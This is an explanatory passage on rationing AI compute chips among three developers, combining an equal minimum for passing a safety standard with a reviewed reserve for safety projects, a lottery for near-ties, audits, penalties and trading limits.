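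A rationer can also combine formulas with evidence. Suppose it gives every developer that passes a safety standard an equal minimum of 15 thousand chips, and all three pass. It puts the other 55 thousand into a reserve for projects that would make AI safer, and reviewers score the applications. The best projects need 15 thousand chips for A, 25 thousand for B and 5 thousand for C. That leaves 10 thousand chips and two projects, one from A that scored 64 and one from B that scored 66. The scores are too close to show which project is better, so the rationer draws lots.

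| Part of the rule | A (thousand chips) | B (thousand chips) | C (thousand chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal minimum | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reserve, clear winners | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Reserve, lottery | 0 or 10 | 10 or 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 or 40 | 50 or 40 | 20 |

No developer gets more than it can use. On average, A gets 35 thousand chips, B 45 thousand and C 20 thousand, compared with 40, 40 and 20 thousand under the uniform rule. Reviewing therefore moves an average of 5 thousand chips from A to B, which is worthwhile only if B's projects are better than A's.

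The equal minimum protects C from richer bidders and from a formula based on past purchases. It also lets developers start using 45 thousand chips while reviewers are still considering the reserve. But A could get a second minimum by splitting in two, as it could under equal shares. Like any pass mark, the safety standard also gives developers no reason to exceed it.

The reserve gives developers that reason, but it brings back the errors and favouritism of need-based rules. It may also supply compute for work that would have happened anyway. If B already uses some of its old chips for safety research, it could move that research to the reserve's chips and use the old ones to make its models more capable. The rationer therefore needs to know how B uses all of its compute.

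Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In one example, a company uses 64 percent for research on capabilities, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for other research. If B's share for other research failed to rise after it won the reserve's chips, the rationer would have reason to suspect substitution. The figures would not measure the quality of the research.

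Random checks discourage false claims if the penalty is large enough. Suppose A considers making a false claim for 10 thousand chips. Auditors check half of all claims and detect four-fifths of the false ones they check, so A has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If caught, it loses both the 10 thousand chips and its 15 thousand minimum. A therefore has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 thousand chips and a 40 percent chance of losing 15 thousand, so on average it breaks even. The rationer has to check more often or impose a larger penalty to make A expect to lose chips by lying. With only three developers, the rationer could check every large claim before awarding chips and use random checks afterward to see whether the developers kept their promises.

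Even with checks, honest developers can submit evidence that is wrong, and officials may hesitate to take compute from a company that hospitals or the armed forces rely on. If officials won't impose a severe penalty, a smaller one that they will impose may deter more lying.

The lottery stops a two-point difference from deciding who gets 10,000 chips, which would have helped in a contest as close as South Korea's second round. It also makes lobbying for one more point less useful. Developers would still argue over how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Each would also want to enter several similar projects to improve its chances, but a limit of one entry per developer would prevent that. If both projects could make good use of 5,000 chips, splitting the block would be better than drawing lots.

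Trading would partly undo the mixture. A earns more from each chip than B does, so it would offer to buy B's minimum. A could end up with 45 thousand chips if B won the lottery's 10 thousand, or 55 thousand if A won them. The rationer could allow developers to sell their minimum, with a limit on each buyer's total, but require them to return reserve chips they don't use. With a limit of 45 thousand, A could still buy 15 thousand chips from B if B won the lottery, or 5 thousand if A won.

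The size of the reserve depends on how much the rationer trusts the evidence. If safety tests are poor, the rationer could start with a reserve of 10 thousand and divide the other 90 thousand by the uniform rule among the developers that pass, giving A and B 35 thousand each and C 20 thousand. It could then enlarge the reserve if later checks showed that high-scoring projects had produced better safety research than low-scoring ones. To make that comparison, it would have to fund a few low-scoring projects.
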